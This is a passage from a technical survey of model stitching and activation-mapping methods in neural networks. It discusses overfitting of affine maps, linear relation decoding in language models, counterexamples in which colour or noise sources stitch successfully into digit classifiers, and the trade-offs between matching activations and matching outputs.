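Scoring the map on prompts it was not fitted on exposes overfitting. If we shuffle the targets, $R^2$ stays at 1 on the fitting prompts but drops to about zero or below on new ones.

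Reducing overfitting doesn't necessarily change which maps work. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted affine maps for 28 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every relation had fewer fitting pairs than the model had dimensions. Ridge regression cut the squared error on new pairs by 62% to 84% compared with the minimum-norm solution.

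They also ranked the relations by how often the mapped vector and the model's own state produced the same next token. The two kinds of map gave almost the same ranking, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. The lower error therefore made little difference to which relations worked best, though it may have raised the rates themselves.

The same experiments also give some support to vector scores. Across relations, the improvement in cosine on new pairs correlated with next-token agreement at 0.86 to 0.90. However, this test applies the model's output head directly to the mapped vector. As with the probes and final hidden states in the previous section, no later layers can amplify an error.

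A held-out set can't show that the map loses a feature if none of the held-out prompts contain it. If a feature, such as a rare name or an unusual token, appears in one prompt in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that it is absent from both 50 fitting prompts and 50 held-out ones. Even if it appears once in the held-out set, losing it barely changes the average reconstruction accuracy.

A held-out test misses more when the prompts share a template. If we fit on 50 sentences of the form "The capital of X is" and test on 50 more, the language, the last word and the kind of answer required are the same in both sets. The bias $b$ can reproduce all of these, and $R^2$ doesn't test them because it subtracts the mean. The map may still fail on a prompt with different wording, such as "Which city governs X?"

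In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested maps on new wordings and datasets. Each map predicted a model's last-token activation under one instruction, such as naming a text's emotion, from its activation on the same text under another, such as naming the topic. For Llama 3 8B, maps fitted on paraphrases of the target instruction predicted activations for the original wording almost as well as maps fitted on that wording, except in the earliest layers.

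Changing the dataset had more effect. When maps fitted on emotional stories were applied to passages in different writing styles, the part of $R^2$ that came from adding a constant vector dropped markedly in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the writing-style passages transferred better to the stories. These tests measured only $R^2$, not behaviour, but they show that a map's score on held-out stories can overestimate how well it reconstructs representations of other text.

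Their main results also suggest why a map fitted on few prompts can get a misleadingly good score. Adding one constant vector accounted for the largest share of the change between instructions, and a few dozen prompts may be enough to estimate that vector because it is an average. Patching in the shifted activation moved the model's answers towards the new task, but maps that also rotated and mixed dimensions moved them further. Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that the smaller, remaining part of the change, which is harder to learn from few prompts, has a disproportionately large effect on behaviour.

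### Prompts and token positions

The rank limit depends on the number of activation vectors, not the number of prompts. Recording 256 positions in each of 50 prompts gives 12,800 vectors, too many for least squares to fit arbitrary targets at width 4,096. This is one reason Heo and colleagues came close to their best accuracy with only 50 sequences of 1,024 tokens, although changing the kind of text still reduced accuracy.

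But positions in the same text aren't independent. For a feature that stays constant throughout a text, such as its language, 256 positions provide no more examples than one does. For other features, a standard correction for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

for estimating an average, where $n$ is the number of prompts, $m$ the number of positions in each, and $\rho$ the correlation between two positions in the same prompt. With 50 prompts, 256 positions and a correlation of 0.1, the 12,800 vectors are worth about 480 independent ones.

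The held-out set should contain whole prompts. If we set aside random tokens, most of them have neighbours from the same sentence in the fitting data, and the score measures how well the map fills gaps in texts it was fitted on. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) chooses the ridge strength by cross-validation over sequences, using 256 sequences of 128 tokens for fitting and 64 others for evaluation.

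The fitting data must also cover the token positions where the map will be used. A map fitted only at the last token may have been fitted only to activations at a colon or the word "is". If it is then applied at every position, it has to extrapolate to other words and to tokens near the start of the text, including the first, where massive activations occur.

### What ridge and reduced rank buy and cost

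Ridge regression makes a small-sample fit more stable, at the cost of the shrinkage of weak directions described earlier.

Ridge regression doesn't remove the rank limit. Its outputs are also the mean target plus a weighted sum of the 50 deviations, so they lie in the same 49 dimensions. A feature that never varied in the fitting prompts is still constant in the outputs, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

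Reduced-rank regression restricts $W$ to a chosen rank $r$. At width 4,096, a matrix of rank 10 has about 82,000 free parameters instead of 16.8 million, so it is less able to fit noise. When the unrestricted map would fit perfectly, the best rank-10 map reproduces the first ten principal components of the 50 target activations and returns the mean in every other direction. Its $R^2$ on the fitting prompts is the share of variance in those ten components. The map therefore keeps directions based on their variance rather than their effect on the model's output, and it loses up to 39 of the 49 directions the data covered.

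### Relation maps from eight examples

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) showed how to avoid the rank limit when the source and target belong to the same model. They studied 47 relations, mainly in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For the relation "plays the instrument", the source is the activation $s$ at the last token of "Miles Davis" in an earlier layer. The target is the final-layer state from which the model predicts "trumpet".

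Eight pairs of activations would give least squares only seven directions. Hernandez and colleagues instead used the model's own derivatives. Let $F(s)$ be the final state that the model computes from $s$. At each example $s_i$, with the other seven examples in the prompt, they calculated the Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ and then averaged:

$$W = \frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(F(s_i)-J_i s_i\bigr).$$

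These derivatives also cover directions in which the eight subjects don't differ. In every category of relation, maps built from them matched the model's predictions better than linear regression on eight examples. For most relations, the scores levelled off after about five examples. The method can't map between two separate models, because it needs a function to differentiate and neither model computes its activations from the other's.

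One of the two scores for the maps was faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the output head produces the same first token from the mapped vector as from the model's own final state. The score included only facts that the model already got right. Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations, but no linear method tested got above 6% for naming a company's chief executive, although GPT-J itself often gave the right answer.

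Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final state $o'$ for a guitarist and the final state $o$ for Davis, calculated

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o'-o),$$

and added $\Delta s$ to Davis's activation. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. Here $W^\dagger$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest singular values. A full inverse would amplify noise: with a singular value of 0.01, an error of 0.1 in $o'-o$ becomes 10 in the edit.

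#### Why the map needed a scaling factor

The plain map had an average faithfulness of only 0.43. When Hernandez and colleagues multiplied $W$ by a factor $\beta$ of 2.25, it rose to 0.59. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, make the reason clearer by rewriting the scaled map as

$$\frac18\sum_i F(s_i) + \frac{\beta}{8}\sum_i J_i(s-s_i).$$

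The first term is the same for every subject, so if $\beta$ is too small, this term dominates and the map gives nearly everyone the same answer. Suppose that for a particular musician, the first term puts "trumpet" 3 logits above "guitar", and at $\beta=1$ the second term puts "guitar" 2 logits above "trumpet". The map's answer is then "trumpet". At $\beta=2.25$, the second term grows to 4.5 logits and the answer becomes "guitar".

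The Jacobians underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another. For four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the actual change was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the change $W$ predicted. They point to layer normalisation, which makes the size of a change hard to predict.

The plateaus around real activations may also contribute, because derivatives measured on a plateau don't reflect any steeper region between plateaus. For example, if two subjects are at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ on the function $\tanh(1.5x)$, the slope at both points is 0.27, but the average slope between them is 0.91, about 3.3 times as steep.

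#### Where faithfulness and causality part

Causality averaged 0.81, compared with 0.59 for faithfulness, and was higher for almost every relation. An edit is an easier test in one respect, because it keeps most of the original activation and only has to push it far enough in a useful direction. The edits were also 2.25 times as long as the scaled map implies, because Hernandez and colleagues found that longer edits worked better.

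Rank and layer also affect the two scores differently. As the inverse kept more singular values, causality rose until the rank reached about 256 and then fell, while faithfulness stayed stable at high rank. In later layers, causality dropped before faithfulness did. The map may not be causing this drop, because inserting another subject's real activation also became less effective there. By then, attention has already carried information about the original subject to other positions.

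Across relations, faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84. This somewhat overstates their agreement, because Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta$ to make the two scores agree and chose the layer and rank for the best causality. When they chose the layer and rank for faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74. At $\beta=1$, it was 0.58.

#### What later work adds

Faithfulness can be high for trivial reasons. With $\beta=0$, the GPT-J map returned the same vector for every subject and still scored 0.17. Lu and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scored about 0.20 in their models, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for the fitted maps. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) prefer causality for this reason in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They also left out the relation between landmarks and continents because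 74% of its answers are Antarctica.

Scoring only the first token adds to the problem. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B answers "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where they studied. A map can match that token without any information about which university the person attended.

Top-token agreement also ignores the model's confidence. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) treats such agreement as a weaker condition than matching the whole distribution. If the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the map gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the top answer is the same, so faithfulness is perfect, but the KL divergence is 0.58 nats. That is nearly as much damage as in the two-coordinate example, where the map lost all the relevant information.

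Even when a map is faithful, part of it may not be specific to the relation it is named for. Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and split each relation's map into a constant term and a subject-dependent term. The complete capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its subject-dependent term with the one from the largest-city map, but the constant term alone gave none. The constant term therefore seems to determine which relation the map answers, and the subject-dependent term supplies information about the country that both relations can use.

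A small sample can also make a linear relationship look absent. Hernandez and colleagues had reported that relations weren't linearly encoded when the target was the answer's output embedding, the vector a model uses to score the answer token. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and trained its maps to maximise cosine similarity, and found that linear maps could predict these embeddings well above chance. Because the training objective also changed, the extra data alone may not explain the new result.

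## Can stitching succeed between representations that carry different information?

In most of the failures so far, a map fits the target activations well but the target model performs badly with its output. A stitched network can also perform well when its two halves represent different information. Researchers have often concluded from good performance that the halves represent the same information, but later experiments produced successful stitches from sources that held no information about what the target had learned to recognise.

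### How stitching became a measure of similarity

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether two image networks with different weights capture the same visual information. An image network's activation is a grid with one vector per region of the image, and the stitching layer applies the same linear filters across the whole grid. Lenc and Vedaldi trained this layer on the classification loss and counted two representations as equivalent if the stitched network (a "Franken-CNN") performed as well as the original.

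Their target was AlexNet, which misclassifies 43% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes. They replaced its early layers with those of a similar network trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of scenes:

| Convolutional layers taken from the source | Error, ImageNet source | Error, Places source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
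| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

Without a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic image codes that different networks share, while later layers are more specific to the task.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) contrasts a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. Its measure is the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the target network's error.

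On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, stitching networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave a penalty of at most 3 percentage points at any layer. Stitching networks that had learned their features without labels into ordinary ones gave a penalty of up to 5 points. When the source had trained on 25,000 images and the target on 10,000, the stitched network performed better than the target. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for the Anna Karenina scenario, and argued that two networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch at every layer.

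Bansal and colleagues also gave a reason to prefer stitching to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that compares which inputs have similar activations in each of two networks. If we append 1,000 coordinates of random noise to an activation, its CKA with the original drops although nothing useful has changed. A stitch can discard the extra coordinates. They acknowledged the drawback that what a stitch can discard depends on the task. To check that the stitching layer wasn't learning the task by itself, they tried an untrained source, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

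*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) independently found that a single affine layer could join networks trained from different starting weights. Even its worst stitch kept 80% of the target's accuracy. The paper interpreted its results more carefully, distinguishing functional similarity (whether one network can do its task with another's activations) from similarity between the activations themselves.

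In one experiment, they stitched a trained network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 between separately trained networks of the same type, and accuracy barely changed. Both halves came from the same network, so the experiment doesn't show a mismatch in information, but it does show that a stitch can succeed without reproducing the geometry of the target's activations.

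### Late layers that fit into early ones

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found the first clear sign of a problem. (This is a different Hernandez from the one who studied relation maps.) The team trained 16 small image networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and, for all 256 ordered pairs, stitched every block of one network into every block of the other. Earlier studies had mostly joined layers at matching depths.

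A source layer fitted the target layer at the same relative depth and all the earlier ones, with an accuracy near 90%. The researchers had expected each source layer to fit only one or two target layers at a similar depth. Stitching an early layer into a much later one worked badly.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful stitch reproduces what the target normally receives. Early layers are usually thought to hold fine visual detail that later layers progressively discard, and a map can't restore detail missing from its input. Either the late layers had kept the detail, or the target could give the right label without it. Depth also explains part of the asymmetry. A late-to-early stitch runs an image through more layers than either network has, while an early-to-late stitch skips layers whose computation an affine map can't reproduce.

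Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues suspected that the stitch was "hacking" the target by producing unrealistic activations that the target still classified correctly. To test this, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the target's own, and compared this with stitches trained to minimise that distance. The ordinary stitches were usually further away, but not by the orders of magnitude they had predicted, so they called the result inconclusive. Some gap was almost inevitable, because only the comparison stitches had been trained to be close. The researchers still believed that two representations that serve the same purpose must, in some sense, encode similar information.

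### Colours stitched into a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested that belief with networks whose information they could control. They started with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and paired each of the ten digits with a background colour. They then made four versions of the data:

| Dataset | Image | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digit on its matching colour | Digit, which the colour also gives away |
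| Digit | Digit on a random colour | Digit |
| Colour | Random digit on a colour | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain patch of colour | Colour |

They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each version. Any of the other networks could then be stitched into the Digit network, with the stitching layer trained and tested on the Correlated images. Following the usual criterion, they counted a stitch as successful if it was at least as accurate as the target alone. These are the accuracies on Correlated images when the cut comes before the first of the network's four main blocks:

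| Network | Alone | As source, with Digit as target | As target, with Digit as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

The Digit network alone scored 97.8%, so every source passed, including two that had learned to classify only by colour. The same was true at the later cuts.

The results also undermine the claim that stitching can show which representation is better. Stitching Colour-Only activations into the Digit network raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and stitching Digit activations into the Colour-Only network raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. By the usual reasoning, this would make each representation better than the other. Stitching the Digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so the stitching layer did more than translate between coordinate systems.

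The Correlated images contain digits, and a network trained on colour may still pass on their shapes. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched the Colour-Only network into a target trained only on greyscale digits, using plain patches of colour to train and test the stitch. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every cut, even though the target's layers had only ever processed greyscale digits. The target's accuracy on digits was 99.0%, but the two figures come from different tasks, so the extra point doesn't mean that colour improved digit recognition.

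They then tried stitching without a source network. For each of ten classes, they drew a random vector the same size as the target's activation (3,136 numbers at one of the cuts) and made 6,000 training examples by adding a little noise to it. These clusters of noise also stitched successfully into the Digit network.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{10}$ be the average source activations for the ten classes, and let $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$ be any ten points that the target's continuation labels 0 to 9. Unless the averages happen to lie in a flat space of fewer than nine dimensions, some affine map satisfies

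$$W\mu_c + b = t_c \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

A map can send each class average $\mu_c$ exactly to its target $t_c$ for the same reason that it could fit a few prompts perfectly. It sends an individual example $\mu_c + \varepsilon$ to $t_c + W\varepsilon$, which gets the right label if $W\varepsilon$ is too small to carry it across a decision boundary, regardless of what the clusters encode.

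Suppose the source activation is near $(1,0)$ for red patches and near $(0,1)$ for green ones. The target's activation is near $(4,0)$ for a handwritten 0 and near $(0,4)$ for a 1, and its continuation outputs "0" whenever the first coordinate is larger. Multiplying the source activation by 4 is then a perfect stitch. A reddish patch at $(0.9, 0.2)$ goes to $(3.6, 0.8)$, and the continuation labels it "0". Also swapping the coordinates would make red come out as "1" instead.

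Smith and colleagues made such a swap in practice by stitching a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the stitched network had to classify an image of a 7 as an 8. At the later cuts, it was as accurate as the original. A network that distinguishes 7s from 8s must have different activations for them, so the stitch succeeded by replacing one digit's activation with another's.

The points $t_c$ don't have to be activations that the target ever produces, and in the colour experiment some probably weren't. A plain patch gives nearly the same vector at every position of an early layer's grid, and the stitching layer applies the same transformation at each one, so the target received an almost uniform grid with no digit outline.

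$R^2$ has a similar weakness. On the Correlated images, a source that carries only the colour can predict the average target activation for each digit. If differences between those averages make up 90% of the target's variance, the map's $R^2$ is 0.9, even though its output contains no information about how a particular 7 was written.

If the cluster explanation is right, a stitch should get worse as the clusters overlap more. Smith and colleagues tested this by widening the noise clusters for one digit classifier, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%.

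It also explains why an untrained source can pass. When they sent colour patches through a ResNet-18 with random weights and stitched it into the greyscale digit classifier, accuracy was again 100% at every cut. Plain colours are already separate in the pixels, and they stay separate through the random layers. Bansal and colleagues' control with an untrained network is therefore informative only if the classes are hard to separate in the input.

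To see whether the target processed the different sources in the same way, Smith and colleagues measured the rank of its activations just after the stitch. The rank is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary, excluding those with less than a thousandth of the largest variance. At two of the cuts, the ranks for the Correlated and Digit sources clearly differed, even though both sources had passed the accuracy test. Sources can therefore match in accuracy and still produce different activations inside the target, though equal ranks wouldn't have shown that the sources carried the same information.

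### Larger networks and unrelated tasks

Smith and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50, a larger network. One target classified spectrograms of birdsong from ten species. Another was trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose altered textures force a network to rely on shape. They also made 1,000 clusters of noise, one for each ImageNet class.

| Source → target | Cut before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final classifier | Target alone |
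|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise → ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The birdsong result is the most striking but perhaps the least informative. The stitch beat the target only at the last cut, where only a single matrix of the birdsong network remains. An affine map followed by a matrix is a linear classifier, so this result mostly shows that ten kinds of photograph are easy to separate using ImageNet features. The noise result is stronger because several blocks of the ImageNet network still had to process the activations. It also shows that the problem isn't confined to ten classes.

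The table also includes failures. The shape-trained network never stitched well into the ordinary one, and noise stitched poorly into the early blocks. In VGG19, another architecture, results with noise varied widely, and one target reached only 40% to 80% depending on the random starting point. Smith and colleagues point out that a failed stitch is hard to interpret, because a good map may exist that training didn't find.

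### What a successful stitch still shows

These experiments do not rule out a weaker reading of stitching. *KLAS* (2026), which uses similarity scores to decide where to join networks, takes high stitched accuracy to mean that the source holds enough task-relevant information for the target, even if the geometry differs. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove an idealised version of this. If the target's continuation makes the best possible use of its own activations and the stitch can be any function, a stitch without loss exists if and only if the source contains all the information about the label that is in the target's activations.

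That statement concerns only the label used to score the stitch, and colour patches contain everything needed to predict colour, so the colour experiment doesn't contradict it. The statement also covers stitching in only one direction. A network's late layer may contain less information than its early layer, so Almudévar and Ortega recommend stitching both ways and reporting the lower score. In the colour experiments, however, stitches worked in both directions between networks that relied on different cues.

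Defenders of stitching can fairly reply to the most extreme cases that Bansal and colleagues' main claim was about networks that solve the same task on the same data. Smith and colleagues deliberately changed the task to rule out leaked digit shapes, training the colour-patch stitch on colours and comparing it with a target trained on digits. The experiment on Correlated images keeps to the original conditions but can't rule out such a leak.

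The counterexamples are still damaging, because the cluster mechanism works just as well when the task stays the same. It does need a source that already separates the classes, however. Photographs of cats and dogs are hard to tell apart using an early layer's activations, so a successful stitch there has to pass on more than a class label. Bansal and colleagues' early-layer results are therefore better evidence of shared content than their late-layer results, since any two accurate classifiers will have well-separated classes at late layers.

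### Is a next-token distribution a hard enough test?

Language modeling is a more demanding test of stitching than ten-way classification. Picking one of ten equally common labels takes 3.3 bits of information, but a language model has to assign a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens, and the right probabilities change from one position to the next.

This leaves the map much less freedom. As with the maps fitted on few prompts, an affine map from a 4,096-dimensional source can generally send up to 4,097 points wherever we like, but those choices determine where it sends every other activation. Ten clusters are well below this limit, while varied text contains far more than 4,097 contexts that require different predictions. A map that works on all of them has to preserve many of the relationships between them. The Gemma stitch that raised the loss by 0.92 nats shows that stitching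 doesn't always work.

Almudévar and Ortega make this idea precise. If two representations contain the same information about a detailed label, they also contain the same information about any coarser label computed from it, but the reverse doesn't hold. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, using the same frozen image networks for both tasks. With rare exceptions, stitches scored at least as well on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes. Matching next-token predictions should likewise be stronger evidence than matching a label that depends only on the next token, such as its part of speech.

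However, a more detailed output only partly answers the objection. Two models can make the same predictions from different cues whenever the cues occur together. Suppose one model recognises French by its accented letters and another by its vocabulary. A stitch between them could preserve the language's identity perfectly on ordinary French text. The difference would appear only on text where the cues disagree, such as French typed without accents.

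A test of stitching also has to compare the detail in the output with what the target would have produced for the same input. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on handwritten digits, and the stitched model drew recognisable digits. Its output was a whole image rather than one of ten labels, but it looked right only because the decoder had learned to draw digits. Fluent text from a stitched language model would be weak evidence of successful stitching for the same reason.

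### Fitting the stitch on images that share an activation

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) agrees that ordinary stitching is misleading and proposes a fix. It argues that ordinary stitching ignores a network's invariances, which are the changes to an input that leave the network's activation the same. For example, changing a 7 to a 3 may leave a colour classifier's activation the same, but it must change a digit classifier's activation. If two networks use the same information, images that produce the same activation in the source network should also produce the same activation in the target network.

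Let $f$ be the source network up to the cut. The test works as follows:

1. Take a training image $x$ and record its activation $f(x)$.
2. Start a new image $x'$ as random noise.
3. Adjust the pixels of $x'$ over 200 small steps to minimise $\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert / \lVert f(x)\rVert$.
4. Run the intact target on $x'$, and train the stitch to reproduce the target's response from $f(x')$.
5. Test the stitched network on real images.

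Suppose the source uses only colour and $x$ is a 7 on red. The new image $x'$ may then be a meaningless scribble on red. A digit classifier's response to the scribble has nothing to do with 7, so the stitch learns to link red to an arbitrary output and fails on real images. If the source uses shape, $x'$ should keep whatever makes the image a 7. The target then responds to it as a 7, and the stitch learns the right link.

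The test works only if the training signal comes from the target. If the signal is the original label of $x$, the stitch receives almost the same activation and exactly the same label as in ordinary stitching, so training is nearly the same. Athanasiadis and colleagues used this case to check their generated images, and stitches trained on the original labels behaved much like ordinary ones. For the test itself, they trained the stitch to match the target's output probabilities, its activation at the cut, or its activations at the cut and several later layers.

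They stitched representations from four networks into a CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a copy trained from different starting weights, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. Without the pixel, the fourth network did little better than chance. They scored each stitched model by how closely its class probabilities matched the original classifier's on each image.

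With ordinary stitching, all four sources agreed closely with the target at deep layers, including the one that relied on the pixel. This held even when the stitch was fitted by direct matching, as expected from the argument about class averages. With the new test, agreement for the pixel-trained source quickly dropped to chance, and the decline was steeper for each successive source in the list.

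The new test also made stitches less likely to use cues that neither network had used before. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a source network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 classifier and added pixels that revealed the class. Ordinary stitches learned to use these pixels with every training signal. Stitches fitted on the generated images relied on them much less, and often hardly at all. This broadly held for other architectures, including image transformers, though stitches trained on output probabilities still used the pixels to some extent.

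Balogh and Jelasity had found that ordinary networks stitch well with robust ones, which are trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. But on the generated images, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between ordinary and robust networks. Pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination.

That finding is a reason for some caution about low scores. Ordinary networks tend to have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each ignores some changes to an image that other networks respond to. An image generated from noise may contain such changes, so the target may respond to it differently even if both networks use the same features in natural photographs. A low score could therefore reflect either different information or different reactions to unusual input. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for functional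 similarity, so they judged the method partly by whether it ranked the sources in the order intuition suggests.

They tested only image classifiers. The method would need some adaptation for language models, because text consists of discrete tokens that can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can. An experimenter could search over token sequences or adjust the embeddings directly, but adjusted embeddings might not correspond to any real text.

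## Should a map be fitted to match activations or to match behaviour?

Some maps fitted to match activations reconstruct them accurately but lead to poor behaviour when their outputs are patched into a model. Training on labels instead has produced some stitches that give good behaviour but carry the wrong information, such as colour in place of digit identity. Researchers have also tried objectives between these two.

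### What each objective rewards

Let $y$ be the target's true activation at the cut and $\hat y$ the mapped one. The continuation computes the output distribution $p$ from $y$ and $\hat p$ from $\hat y$. The corresponding activations at a later layer $l$ are $y^{(l)}$ and $\hat y^{(l)}$. The correct label or next token is $t$.

| Objective | Loss on one example | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | $\lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2$ | How strongly the continuation responds to each part of the error |
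| Task loss | $-\log \hat p(t)$ | What the target itself would have computed |
| Output KL | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p)$ | How the continuation arrives at its output |
| Later-layer matching | $\sum_{l}\lVert \hat y^{(l)} - y^{(l)}\rVert^2$ | Errors at the cut that later layers remove |

Direct matching needs only stored activations. Chen and colleagues' round-trip penalty is similar, since it never runs the target's later layers. The other objectives in the table run those layers at every training step and pass gradients back through them. Later-layer matching has several versions, including one from Athanasiadis and colleagues that also counts the error at the cut.

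"Task-loss matching" can mean training a map on the target model's output probabilities or on the correct labels. Csiszárik and colleagues trained their stitches on the output probabilities. The cross-entropy with those probabilities equals the output KL plus a constant, so they were minimising output KL. This gave nearly perfect accuracy on one image network, while direct matching did much worse and failed completely at several layers. Training on the labels gave them very similar results, but Athanasiadis and colleagues report that the two objectives can behave differently.

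Output KL looks very different from direct matching, but for small errors both can lead to the same map. By the earlier approximation, the average KL is half the average of $\delta^{\top}G\delta$, where $\delta = \hat y - y$ and $G$ measures the continuation's sensitivity. If $G$ is the same for every example, the best $W$ satisfies

$$G\sum_i (\hat y_i - y_i)\,h_i^{\top} = 0 .$$

The least-squares map already satisfies this equation because it makes the sum zero. Each target coordinate has its own row of $W$, so improving the prediction of one never worsens another, and there is no trade-off between coordinates for $G$ to affect. Training on KL can therefore beat unrestricted least squares only if one of these assumptions fails. The map may have a limited rank or a strong ridge penalty, the errors may be too large for the approximation, or the sensitivity may change with context, as Shafran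 and Geva found in language models.

Task loss differs more fundamentally, because the target's own activation usually doesn't minimise it. If $q$ is the true distribution of the next token, a change $\Delta z$ in the logits changes the expected loss by about

$$(p-q)^{\top}\Delta z + \tfrac12\,\Delta z^{\top}F\,\Delta z .$$

The second term is the KL from before. The first term is zero for every $\Delta z$ only if the target's predictions are already perfect. Otherwise, the map can lower the task loss by moving away from the true activation in a direction that corrects the target's mistakes. Suppose the target gives a token a probability of 0.7 when the true frequency is 0.9. A map that raises the probability to 0.9 lowers the task loss by 0.12 nats, but raises the KL from the target's own output from 0 to 0.15 nats.

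### Layers that match other layers better than themselves

Balogh and Jelasity ran a very easy test of whether task loss and direct matching can identify the blocks that should match best. They trained ten ResNet-18 image networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then stitched every block of each network to every block of the same network. A block should match itself best, since a map that changes nothing gives back the original network. They also stitched between networks with different starting weights, where the best match should be the block at the same position.

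| How similarity is measured | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, different networks | Transformer, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task-loss training | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Distance after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA, without stitching | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
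| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss training failed to identify the same block for 29 of the 80 ResNet blocks and 91 of the 120 transformer blocks. Balogh and Jelasity started each stitch from the direct-matching solution, which was already a perfect copy when a block was stitched to itself. Training caused the failures by moving away from that solution.

The percentages may exaggerate the problem, because most stitches had excellent accuracy even between distant blocks, so a tiny difference could decide which block ranked first. Direct matching is also easy within one network, because it recovers the perfect copy. Between different transformers, the block with the highest stitched accuracy under direct matching was the right one barely more often than chance.

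Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss training was producing off-distribution activations that the continuation happened to classify correctly. To test this, they trained a separate detector for each layer. A detector is a classifier that takes the layer's activations as input and assigns each one an energy,

$$E = -\log\sum_c e^{z_c},$$

where $z_c$ is the detector's logit for class $c$. With ten classes, one logit of 10 and nine of 0 give an energy of about $-10$, while ten logits of 0 give $-2.3$. They first trained the detector to classify the target's activations on CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it to give different energies to activations from a large set of unrelated images. Finally, they ran it on the stitched activations for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and used AUC to measure how well the energy separated these from the target's own.

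After task-loss training, most stitched activations were clearly off-distribution, and the detector's AUC was often close to 1. The exceptions were early blocks stitched to themselves or to the corresponding block in another network. With direct matching, stitches that kept high accuracy produced activations that the detector couldn't distinguish from real ones, and stitches that produced off-distribution activations had low accuracy. This supports the suspicion that Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues had been unable to confirm by measuring distances. However, the detector doesn't show whether the continuation processes off-distribution activations unusually, since they could differ from real ones in directions that the continuation ignores.

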